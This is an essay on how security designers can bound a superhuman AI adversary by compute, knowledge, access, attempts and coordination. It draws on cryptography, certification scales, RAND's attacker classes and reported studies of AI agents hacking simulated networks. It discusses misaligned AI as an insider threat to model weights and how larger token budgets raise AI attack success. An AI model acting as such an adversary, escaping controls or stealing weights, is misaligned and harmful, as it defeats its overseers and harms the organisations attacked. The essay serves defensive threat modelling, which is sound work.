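# Defining the resource bounds of a superhuman AI adversary

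## What it means to bound an adversary by its resources

In computer security, an adversary is the opponent against whom a designer states a guarantee. It may want to read a secret, forge a message or take over a machine, and the designer assumes it will choose the best strategy available. An adversary model specifies what the adversary has, knows and can reach. Every claim of security rests on such a model, even if nobody has written it down. A door lock that keeps out a curious neighbour may not keep out a locksmith, so calling the lock "secure" doesn't specify which of them it is meant to stop.

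Until recently, the opponents that designers considered were people, usually with computers. An AI system can now be the opponent, and it may be better than any person at some of the tasks involved. The designer then has to state limits for an opponent whose ideas the designer may be unable to anticipate. Cryptography and mechanism design, a branch of economics, both have long experience with opponents who act cleverly in their own interest. Mechanism designers usually list the moves open to a participant and prove something about all of them, while cryptographers usually limit the opponent's resources and prove something about everything it could do with them.

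### Listing the moves

Mechanism designers write rules for auctions, elections or taxes so that people who pursue their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. To prove that the rules work, they fix a strategy set, an explicit list of the moves the proof covers. The textbook case is the second-price auction, which the economist Vickrey proposed in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. Buyers submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

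Under this rule, a buyer can never do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever the rivals do. Suppose a buyer values a painting at $100. If the highest rival bid is $80, a bid of $100 wins the painting for $80, a gain of $20. A bid of $90 would win at the same price, since the rival's bid sets the price, and a bid of $70 would lose the painting and forgo the gain. If the highest rival bid is $120, a bid of $100 loses, but winning would mean paying $120 for something worth $100 to the buyer. The buyer therefore doesn't need to study the rivals, and a brilliant bidder has no advantage over a dull one as long as both do nothing except bid.

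That last condition matters a great deal. The strategy set is infinite, since it contains every possible sum of money, but it leaves out most of what a determined opponent might try. Vickrey's argument assumes that bidders do not collude, and his paper describes ways to cheat that the argument does not cover. A seller can submit a fake bid just under the top one to raise the price, or a corrupt sales agent and the top bidder can pay the second bidder to keep quiet, so that the price falls to the third-highest bid. A bidder can also use several identities, which can be profitable when several items are on sale. Auctions today run on software, and a bidder who breaks into the server can read the sealed bids or rewrite the second-highest one. The theorem remains true in that case, but it does not apply to what happened.

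In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, may still need enforcement. Some economists say it needs none, but they compare only the legal strategies with one another. Real players choose from what Hurwicz called the true strategy domain, which contains every feasible action, legal or illegal, and an illegal action may benefit a player more. On his account, enforcement succeeds when the consequences of breaking the rules make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones.

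To check that condition directly, a designer would have to know what the illegal strategies are, which is unlikely when the opponent is more inventive than the designer. One of Hurwicz's own examples suggests limiting the opponent's resources instead. He recalled that some tribes punished an offender by leaving him on an island without a boat, too far out to swim ashore. The tribe didn't have to guard him or anticipate his escape plans, because he lacked the means to carry them out.

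### Limiting what the adversary can spend

Cryptographers made bounding an adversary by its resources into a method. In *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2019) argues that assumptions about the adversary's strategy are worth little, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for attacks the designer did not foresee. The only assumptions Goldreich considers justified are about the adversary's computational abilities.

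In the version known as concrete security, the guarantee has this form:

> Every adversary that runs for at most t computing steps and makes at most q queries succeeds with probability at most ε.

A query is a request to the system under attack, for example to encrypt a message of the adversary's choosing. The number ε (epsilon) depends on t and q, and a useful theorem states how. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) defines ε as a maximum over all adversaries that stay within the stated resources, so it covers even the cleverest one. For secrecy, the paper measures the advantage over plain guessing, because anyone who knows that a message is either "buy" or "sell" can be right half the time without breaking anything. It also counts t and q separately, whereas earlier work had included queries in the running time. The distinction matters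 because getting samples from someone else's system is usually harder than computing on one's own machine. The paper includes the size of the adversary's program in t, so a giant table of answers prepared in advance counts toward the limit.

Guessing a secret key is the simplest case to work through. Suppose the key consists of 128 random bits and the adversary can only submit guesses and learn whether each one is right. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, all equally likely. Each new guess is right with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, at most one guess can be right, and a wrong guess reveals nothing except that this key is wrong. The probability that q different guesses include the key is therefore

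ε = q / 2¹²⁸.

An adversary that made a billion billion guesses every second for a year would have about a one in ten trillion chance of success. If it worked a million times faster, its chance would still be about one in ten million. Ingenuity would not improve these odds, because no order of guessing is better than any other.

An adversary that holds one message together with its encrypted form can test keys on its own hardware without contacting the target, so the key is protected by the limit on t rather than q. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), an older cipher with a 56-bit key, shows how much this protection depends on the adversary's hardware. Bellare and Rogaway (2005), in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, calculate that one fast chip would need about 45.7 years to try 2⁵⁵ keys, the average number that a search takes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,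 spent $250,000 on a machine with many chips working in parallel that finds a key in 56 hours. The cipher had not become weaker, but planning for an adversary with a single chip would have underestimated the threat.

Key length can also mislead by overstating the work an attack requires. Encrypting twice with DES under two separate keys gives a combined key of 112 bits, which seems to require 2¹¹² trials. But an adversary with a message and its encrypted form can encrypt the message under all 2⁵⁶ possible first keys, decrypt the encrypted form under all 2⁵⁶ possible second keys, and look for matching results. This takes about 2⁵⁷ operations, plus a few more such pairs to rule out false matches. It also takes more than a million terabytes of storage, which Bellare and Rogaway judged impractical, so a bound on computing steps alone would leave out the main obstacle to this attack. More generally,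 a count of guesses covers only one strategy, while the formula with t, q and ε has to cover them all.

To get that wider coverage, cryptographers prove that any successful attack on a scheme would also break some simpler component, and then assume that the component is sound. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, gives an example for CBC MAC, a method of attaching a tag to a message so that the receiver can detect forgeries. An adversary that runs for time t and sees q correctly tagged messages, each n blocks long, can forge a new tag with probability at most

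ε + (3q²n² + 1) / 2ˡ,

where l is the number of bits in a block and ε here stands for the chance of telling the underlying cipher apart from a random function in about the same time. Put in numbers for a 64-bit block and messages of 16 blocks. After a million messages the second term is about 1 in 24,000. After 134 million it is three in four, and the guarantee is nearly worthless. With a 128-bit block it is still far below one in a billion billion. The designer learns from this when to change the key, without having imagined a single attack.

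Schemes designed in this way have also withstood unexpected attacks. In the 1990s Daniel Bleichenbacher found an attack on PKCS#1, an encryption standard widely used in web browsers, in which the adversary submits ciphertexts of its own choosing. The attack failed against OAEP, the scheme that replaced it, although Bellare, one of OAEP's two designers, admits that they had not thought of the attack when they designed the scheme. In 2001, however, Victor Shoup showed that OAEP's original proof did not establish security against an adversary that chooses each ciphertext based on earlier answers, as Bleichenbacher's attack does. Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern then supplied a proof for OAEP used with RSA. It covers every such adversary within the stated resources, assuming that the RSA function is hard to invert and substituting an idealised random function for a real one.

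The word "every" in these theorems ranges only over computations, however, and the adversary model still fixes the channels through which those computations reach the target. Bellare and Rogaway state that cryptographers assume the adversary cannot break into the machine that holds the key, and that they leave the machine's protection to the people who secure computer systems. An adversary that steals the key from memory exceeds neither t nor q, but it uses access that the model does not grant, much like the bidder in the auction server.

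### The Dolev-Yao model

One influential adversary model combines the two approaches. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, studied protocols in which two users exchange encrypted messages over a network. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which only they can use to decrypt it. The attacker can obtain, block and replace any message on the network. It is also a legitimate user and can start conversations with anyone.

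Their opening example shows what an attacker can do with this reach. Alice encrypts a secret with Bob's public key and sends it under her name. To acknowledge it, Bob decrypts the secret, encrypts it again with the named sender's public key and sends it back. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with its own and forwards the message to Bob, who follows the protocol and returns the secret encrypted with the attacker's key. The attacker can now read the secret without having broken any encryption, and it needed hardly any computation.

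Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text repairs the protocol, and Dolev and Yao prove the repaired version secure against "arbitrary behavior of the saboteur". Adding another layer of encryption to the repaired version makes it breakable again, although the extra layer looks like a precaution. The attacker intercepts Bob's reply and wraps it in a new message to Alice. Alice follows the protocol, and her answer removes a layer of encryption. After two rounds of this, the attacker has the secret.

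"Arbitrary" here means that the attacker may combine the listed operations (encrypting with anyone's public key, decrypting with its own private key, adding or removing names, and prompting other users to reply) in any order and any number of times, with no bound t or q. It can do nothing else. For example, it cannot guess a key or tamper with the directory of public keys, because Dolev and Yao assume perfect encryption and a secure directory. They acknowledge that other kinds of sabotage exist.

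Because of this restriction, the paper can give efficient procedures for deciding whether a protocol in either of its two classes is secure. Against an AI adversary, a proof in the Dolev-Yao model rules out any plan made of known moves, however long or devious, but it does not cover new moves.

### Computational and information-theoretic security

Guarantees can also differ in what would make them fail. In an internal Bell Labs memorandum, Shannon (1945) distinguished "theoretical secrecy" (whether an opponent with unlimited time could solve a cipher) from "practical secrecy" (how to make the solution difficult when one exists). These are now called information-theoretic and computational security.

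The one-time pad is the standard example of information-theoretic security. The sender combines each bit of the message with one bit of a random key, flipping the message bit when the key bit is 1. An adversary that intercepts the result cannot tell which message of that length was sent, because each one would produce that result under exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. A faster computer does not help, because the intercepted result does not contain the missing information. The key must be at least as long as the message, as the course chapter *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems* explains, and must never be reused. These requirements are impractical for most systems.

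Most systems rely on computational security, which holds only while the adversary lacks the computing power or the algorithm to break it. Stinson's *Cryptography* (1995) defines it by the number of operations required by the best algorithm for breaking the system, which may be one that nobody has discovered. Nobody has proved that any practical cipher meets this standard. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. No such functions exist if P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). Goldreich's justification for assuming that they exist is "the combined beliefs of hundreds (or thousands) of researchers".

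Those beliefs rest largely on the fact that capable people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms. This is decent evidence that people can't find them, but weaker evidence that a more capable adversary couldn't.

The 128-bit key from earlier can have either kind of protection. If the adversary can only submit guesses, its chance of success after q guesses is at most q / 2¹²⁸, however much it can compute. Once the adversary has a message and its encrypted form, the protection is only computational.

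### What "superhuman" means, and what it does not

A superhuman adversary is one that outperforms the best people at the tasks relevant to an attack, such as finding flaws in software or persuading an employee to reveal a password. It still has limits. For example, it is no better than chance at guessing random keys, though it may be very good at guessing a password that a person made up.

Cryptographic definitions, which treat an adversary as an algorithm, suit a superhuman AI better than one might expect. The course text *Formal Models for Cryptography* asks whether this treatment is realistic, given that people use judgement and intuition. That doubt mostly disappears for an AI model, which is a program. Greater intelligence does not raise ε, because ε is already a maximum over all programs within the bounds. Intelligence still matters because it may help the adversary find an algorithm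 that the designers assumed did not exist, or a way to get more steps, queries or access than the security model allowed.

Hardly any security guarantee holds against an adversary without limits. With unlimited computing, exhaustive search recovers the key of any ordinary cipher from a few samples, and ε becomes 1. With unlimited attempts, the adversary can guess every password. Even the one-time pad fails if the adversary can read the page on which the key is written. A designer comparing two systems would find both insecure against such an adversary, and so could not use the result to choose between them. Bounds that are too tight do more harm, because people then trust a proof that does not describe the adversary they face.

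Bounds on an AI adversary can apply to five resources. Compute is the number of computing steps it can run, and corresponds to t in the formula. Knowledge includes facts about the target, skills, and attack methods that others may not have discovered; cryptographers deal with such methods by conjecture. Access is the range of systems, people and physical objects the adversary can reach, which cryptographers mostly fix by assumption. The number of attempts is how many times it can try against the real target before something stops it, and its nearest counterpart in the formula is q. Coordination among copies is the degree to which many running copies of one model can share a plan and pool their resources. Cryptographers already assume the worst about coordination, since their single adversary represents every source of threat at once.

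## How security evaluators rate human attackers, and what changes with AI

People who certify products or protect data centres have long had to state how strong an attacker they plan for. They can't give values of t and q for a burglar or a spy agency, so they use rough scales based on things they can estimate, such as how long an attack takes and how much skill it needs. The designers of the two most developed scales had human attackers in mind, and an AI adversary fits some parts of these scales much better than others.

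### Attack potential

Under the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, an evaluator looks for ways to break a product and scores the attacks that work. The score, called attack potential, estimates the effort an attack needs, from first noticing the weakness to exploiting it. It is the sum of the points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
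|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access, or none needed 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
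| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Expertise means general skill, such as familiarity with internet protocols, while knowledge of the target concerns one product. "Restricted" information, for example, is shared under non-disclosure agreements, and only a few individuals have "critical" information. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. It is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples, and "difficult" if it needs at least a month of access or at least a hundred samples. Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can readily download. Bespoke equipment is specially made, subject to controlled distribution or very expensive.

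A total of 0 to 9 points counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. A product earns the highest of five certification levels if no attack rated High or below succeeds against it, so a single working attack rated at 21 points fails it. An attack rated at 25 points or more can remain in a certified product as a known "residual" vulnerability, because the certificate does not cover attackers that strong.

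Suppose specialists from several fields would need more than six months to find and exploit a flaw. The attack scores 19 points for time and 8 for expertise, 27 in total, even if the design is public, access is unlimited and the tools are standard. With that score, the product could keep the highest certificate even though the evaluator knows the attack would work.

The Common Criteria method describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them. It also states that several flaws together may be easier to exploit than their separate scores suggest. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a set of slides from an industry body that certifies secure devices, describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that chained four flaws. Finding each flaw earned only 6 to 8 points in the variant of the method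 for smartcards, which has its own point values and bands. According to O'Donoghue, almost every known remote attack on such systems combines several flaws, but the smartcard method does not really account for such attacks.

### Operational capacity

Attack potential describes an attack. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, classifies the operations that attackers can mount. The think tank wanted to help AI companies protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy. It defined five classes of operational capacity:

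| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
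| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 also covers insiders, who may have much less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but already have access to the organisation.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and, with their help, rated 38 routes to the weights for each class. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. The imagined victim is an average technology company with ordinary protections, except that where a route targets a specific defence, the company has that defence. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remain. These are some of the scores RAND arrived at:

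| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

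The chance of finding and exploiting an unknown flaw rises from under 20 percent for OC1 to between 60 and 80 percent for OC3. Skill and time probably account for much of that rise. Computer skills help much less with an armed break-in. Most of the attack routes that score 1 for every class up to OC3, and higher for a state, involve buildings, hardware or staff.

The scores are rough averages of expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and the weaker classes of attacker, but disagreed more about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence, and the stronger classes, OC4 and OC5. The scale is therefore least certain near the top, where a designer would first look for a comparison with a superhuman adversary.

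*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five classes to the theft of research ideas, drawing on 20 experts and covering 44 routes. The experts considered several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and leaks through former employees. Such attacks succeed because the defender made a mistake, so an attacker's lack of skill was never much protection.

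*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) already takes the highest class, OC5 operations, as the primary adversary to defend against. The preliminary draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level of protection by 2028 or 2029. A main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research. The company would keep its models on a network with no outside connection and the weights in enclaves that run only approved, signed code. Two people would have to be present in the most sensitive areas. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave should prevent theft of the weights even if the other measures fail.

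That last measure depends very little on how clever the thief is. It works equally well against 1,000 experts and against a model more skilled than all of them, as long as neither can remove the limit. The OC5 definition fits an AI adversary less well in another respect, because it describes an institution that first has to gain access. A model that does research inside the company starts with access that a foreign agency might need years to get. Thiergart and colleagues recognise a distinct form of insider threat from misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. They expect many of the same defences to help against it, but their first version contains no defences specific to misaligned AI.

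### AI agents and people on the same tasks

Two RAND studies published within a month of each other show how quickly a rating based on human skill can go out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of differing skill attempted hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges included three complete attack chains, in which participants had to complete every step to succeed.

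Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about how AI affects performance on them. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimated effects on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant. Safety training also hindered participants with AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those who did had to follow up three or more times.

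Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer and act on the results. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had had eight hours for the harder ones. The whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

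This was a retest, not a second randomised trial. The models were newer and also acted directly instead of advising a person, so Sperisen and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, though an attacker can have both. One model also built on another's progress against the same target, which saved it time and money. A more serious limitation is that nobody was trying to detect the intruder or shut it out. Even so, an hour and $20 are far below the several days and $1,000 that define OC1.

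Hacking contests have changed in a similar way. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) compares two years of the BSidesSF contest. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge, but in 2026, 16 teams solved them all. The top ten teams in 2026 had fully automated the work, and most solutions arrived minutes after a challenge's release. The challenges had not become much easier. The contestants were presumably not laymen, so the results are better evidence about the time attackers need than about the expertise they need. On expertise, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that in 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience.

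### Expertise or equipment?

Suppose an AI model lets a person with no security training build a working attack on the 27-point flaw within a week. The score for time falls from 19 to 1, and the score for expertise falls from 8 to 0. The total is now 1, which is rated Basic, so the product fails at every certification level even though nobody has changed it. The evaluator can't keep the old score on the grounds that human experts would still need half a year, because the Common Criteria method uses the lower-scoring combination when one factor can replace another.

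This calculation treats the model as standard equipment, which earns no points. An evaluator could instead score it as "multiple experts", since the attack still takes expert work and the model now does it. That gives 8 points plus 1 for time, or 9, which is still Basic. The rating doesn't change because time accounts for 18 of the 26 points lost. The choice does matter if the attacker also needs sensitive design information, worth 7 points. The attack then scores 8 if the model counts as equipment, and the product fails every level. If the model counts as expertise, the attack scores 16, or Moderate, and the product passes the three lower levels.

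When a person attacks with the help of an AI model, the model is better counted as equipment than as expertise. The points are useful because they reflect how hard something is to obtain, and anyone can rent a model with expert skills for a few dollars. The Common Criteria method already allows for freely circulating attack tools that other people built and that take little expertise to use. Counting models as equipment also separates those that anyone can use from those whose developers restrict access. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected users, would fit the definition of bespoke equipment and earn 7 points. The flaw from the example would then score 8 instead of 1.

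A model is unusual equipment, though, because it makes many of the decisions an expert would make and works better for some people than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the model did more work per instruction for people with greater expertise in the subject. These were coding sessions rather than attacks, but they are a reason to test an attack with real laymen before scoring expertise as 0. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a "new topic" under a different factor, the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack. If evaluators changed only the time score, they would still award up to 8 points for human experts whom the attacker may no longer need.

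If the AI is itself the adversary, it has no operator whose expertise could be scarce. The need for skill then protects the product only if the model lacks that skill, and an evaluator who can't show that the model lacks it should award no points for expertise. The scale also has no level above "multiple experts". More importantly, although the scoring treats resources carefully, it covers only the attack scenarios that evaluators list at the start. Like a strategy set, that list omits any attack nobody on the team has thought of.

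RAND's classes are hard to apply to AI for another reason. Each class includes all the capacities of those below it, so skill, money, time and access rise together. A person with $1,000 and a capable model may have the technical skill of an OC3 team but none of its money for bribes. A designer could adapt the scale by choosing a class separately for each attack route, such as the OC3 scores or higher for finding unknown flaws and the OC1 scores for bribery and break-ins. For an AI that already works inside the company, the designer would also have to add an insider's access.

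### When skill is no longer scarce

Both scales are based on the assumption that an attacker has to find, pay for and wait for skilled work. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive abilities, calls this assumption "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale* and argues that defenders can no longer rely on it. Its example is a 50-person software firm, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion even if its defences are poor, because the experts have more valuable targets. Attack-potential scores don't include that reasoning, but it affects which attackers a firm plans for. If expert work becomes cheap, the firm may need protection that only banks and governments used to buy.

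Certificates can also go out of date while they are still valid. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of whose obligations apply from December 2027, a manufacturer assesses a product when it goes on the market and again only after a substantial modification. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that a product can pass this assessment and become easy to exploit soon afterwards, simply because finding its flaws has become easier. The drop from 27 points to 1 is an example of this.

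The paper cites figures showing that the median delay between a flaw becoming public and attackers exploiting it fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Much of that fall came before AI agents could do such work, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The paper's remedy is continuous defence by AI agents, which is close to what the author's employer develops, but the case for putting a date on every rating doesn't depend on that remedy. An evaluator could name the AI model and budget behind each score, and repeat the test when a better model appears. The evaluator would then have to convert the time factor from human hours into tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

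AI changes the other factors less. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, concludes that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but that the attacker still needs access to the target, a way to check that the attack works, and operational judgement. An attack on industrial equipment also depends on engineering details that differ from site to site. The Common Criteria scheme would mostly assign points for these obstacles under knowledge of the target and window of opportunity, and an attacker's intelligence alone does not remove those points.

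Speed can lower the score for access, though. An attack that needs a month of access gets 10 points, but only 4 if an AI can do the same work in a week. The scheme also rates some attacks as impossible because the window is too short, and gives the example of a two-week attack on a key that the owner changes every week. If an AI needs three days, the key is exposed for the rest of each week, and the evaluator has to score an attack that was previously ruled out.

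An attack that a layman can complete within a week using a public AI model scores at most 22 points (1 for time, up to 11 for knowledge and up to 10 for access). Any known attack that scores below 25 counts against the highest certificate, so a product open to this one can't hold that certificate, however secret its design.

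## Compute: what it limits and how it is measured

An evaluator who measures an adversary's resources in tokens instead of human hours has to know how much computation the adversary can run and how much work that computation will do. Physics sets an absolute limit on the amount of computation, but chips, electricity and money set a far lower limit in practice. The work that a given amount of computation does depends on the model, and it changed a great deal within 2026 alone.

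### The energy cost of a search

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't erase information without giving off heat. Resetting a bit to zero turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into a single one, and the surroundings have to take up the disorder that the bit has lost. The least heat per erased bit is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

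An adversary that tries every possible 128-bit key and erases only one bit per trial needs about 10¹⁸ joules at Landauer's minimum. The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, so this ideal search would take some 14 hours' worth. A rich enough adversary could supply that much energy, but no real machine comes close to this efficiency. Testing a key means running the cipher, which takes thousands of operations. If each trial erases 10,000 bits, the search takes 16 years of world energy use. Real chips also give off far more heat per operation than Landauer's minimum. Bitcoin-mining chips, which are engineered to repeat one small calculation with as little energy as possible, use roughly 10 to 20 trillionths of a joule each time. At that rate, 2¹²⁸ trials would take millions of years of world energy use.

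Even the ideal machine could not try every 256-bit key. Erasing one bit per trial would take about 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second, so the adversary would have to capture its entire output for about 3 × 10²² years, or two trillion times the age of the universe. Cooling the computer to the temperature of deep space would cut the energy about a hundredfold, but the search would still need more than 10²⁰ years of the Sun's output.

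Landauer's bound sets no minimum energy for the steps of a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards and so erases nothing. Nobody has built one large enough to threaten a key. The physical limit on speed would still allow a fast search in theory. Under Bremermann's limit, which is derived from relativity and quantum mechanics, a computer with the mass of the Earth could try 2²⁵⁶ possibilities in a little over two minutes. The protection in the Sun calculation therefore depends on the energy cost of erasing bits, and it would vanish if someone found a way to compute without erasing them.

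Quantum computers are the other exception. Their basic steps are reversible, and Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds one key among N in about √N steps. Finding a 128-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, and finding a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸. The steps must run in sequence, so dividing the search among 100 quantum computers makes it only ten times faster. A designer concerned about quantum search can use a 256-bit key.

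All of these figures assume that the adversary has to search. Physics limits how many operations it can run, but the number an attack needs depends on what the adversary knows. A better algorithm lowers that number, as the attack on double encryption with DES did, and so lowers the energy needed. AES, the cipher that replaced DES, has held up much better. The best published attack on its 128-bit version takes about 2¹²⁶ operations, a saving of less than fourfold over search.

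### Attacks that need very little computing

Physical limits protect keys because searching for a key takes an enormous number of operations, but breaking into a company usually takes far fewer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of the better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

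If each token takes a trillion operations, a round number for a very large model, the run took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 2⁶⁶, or less than a billionth of a billionth of 2¹²⁸. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's minimum energy for the whole break-in would be about 200 joules, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for 20 seconds. Physical laws don't prevent an adversary from doing that much computing, so a designer who wants to limit the adversary's computing has to look at what it can buy, rent or take over.

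### Chips, power and money

Processing tokens requires chips, which need housing, power and money. Suppose again that a token takes a trillion operations, and that one data-centre chip performs 300 trillion useful operations a second. The chip then handles 300 tokens a second, or about 9.5 billion a year. A thousand such chips handle 9.5 trillion tokens a year and draw 1.5 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling. These are illustrative round numbers, which a designer would replace with measurements from the actual hardware.

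Outsiders can check every quantity in that calculation. A cloud provider knows how many tokens it has sold to a customer, the owner of a building can count the chips in it, and the electricity company can read the meter. None of them has to understand what the model is planning, and the model can't make a chip faster by disguising its intentions. But it could write more efficient software for the chip, so a cautious designer bases the calculation on the chip's peak speed.

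A token budget limits an adversary only if something outside the model enforces it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that models with openly downloadable weights now trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months and are much cheaper to run. An adversary who runs such a model on private hardware has no provider that could meter the tokens or cut off the account. For a model that works inside an AI company, the safe estimate of its compute is the total capacity of every chip it could reach.

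### What a larger budget buys

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. Evaluators used to cap it at modest levels because older models mostly repeated themselves without making progress when given more. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular raised the caps. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and let the models summarise their earlier work when they ran short of memory. About 8 percent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which each test a single skill such as exploiting a website, were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so the old caps had saved little money per attempt.

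The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at 5.4 percentage points each. The first doubling takes 2 million more tokens and the last one 25 million. At the same rate, reaching 60 percent would take about 2.4 billion tokens. An adversary with plenty of money can keep improving its chances, but each equal gain costs about twice as much as the one before.

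Longer attacks follow a similar pattern. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and on a simulated industrial control system. Progress grew log-linearly, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which required no particular skill from the operator, improved results by up to 59 percent, with no plateau in that range.

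None of these models finished The Last Ones in that study, and the best run completed 22 steps. AISI later estimated that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from its first estimate of 14. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the network was safe from all the models.

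The same report shows that a larger token budget can lengthen a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models, at 80 percent success on narrow cyber tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI has kept the smaller budget in its regular measurements to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A designer who took the 2-hour figure as a bound would underestimate any adversary who can afford 20 times as many tokens, and at these prices almost anyone can.

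### Where more compute stops helping

The clearest exception is HealthBench, which grades models' responses to medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 10 million tokens per conversation instead of the usual 16,000. The average score rose by only 0.3 points, and every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, just a tenfold increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens added almost 12 percentage points.

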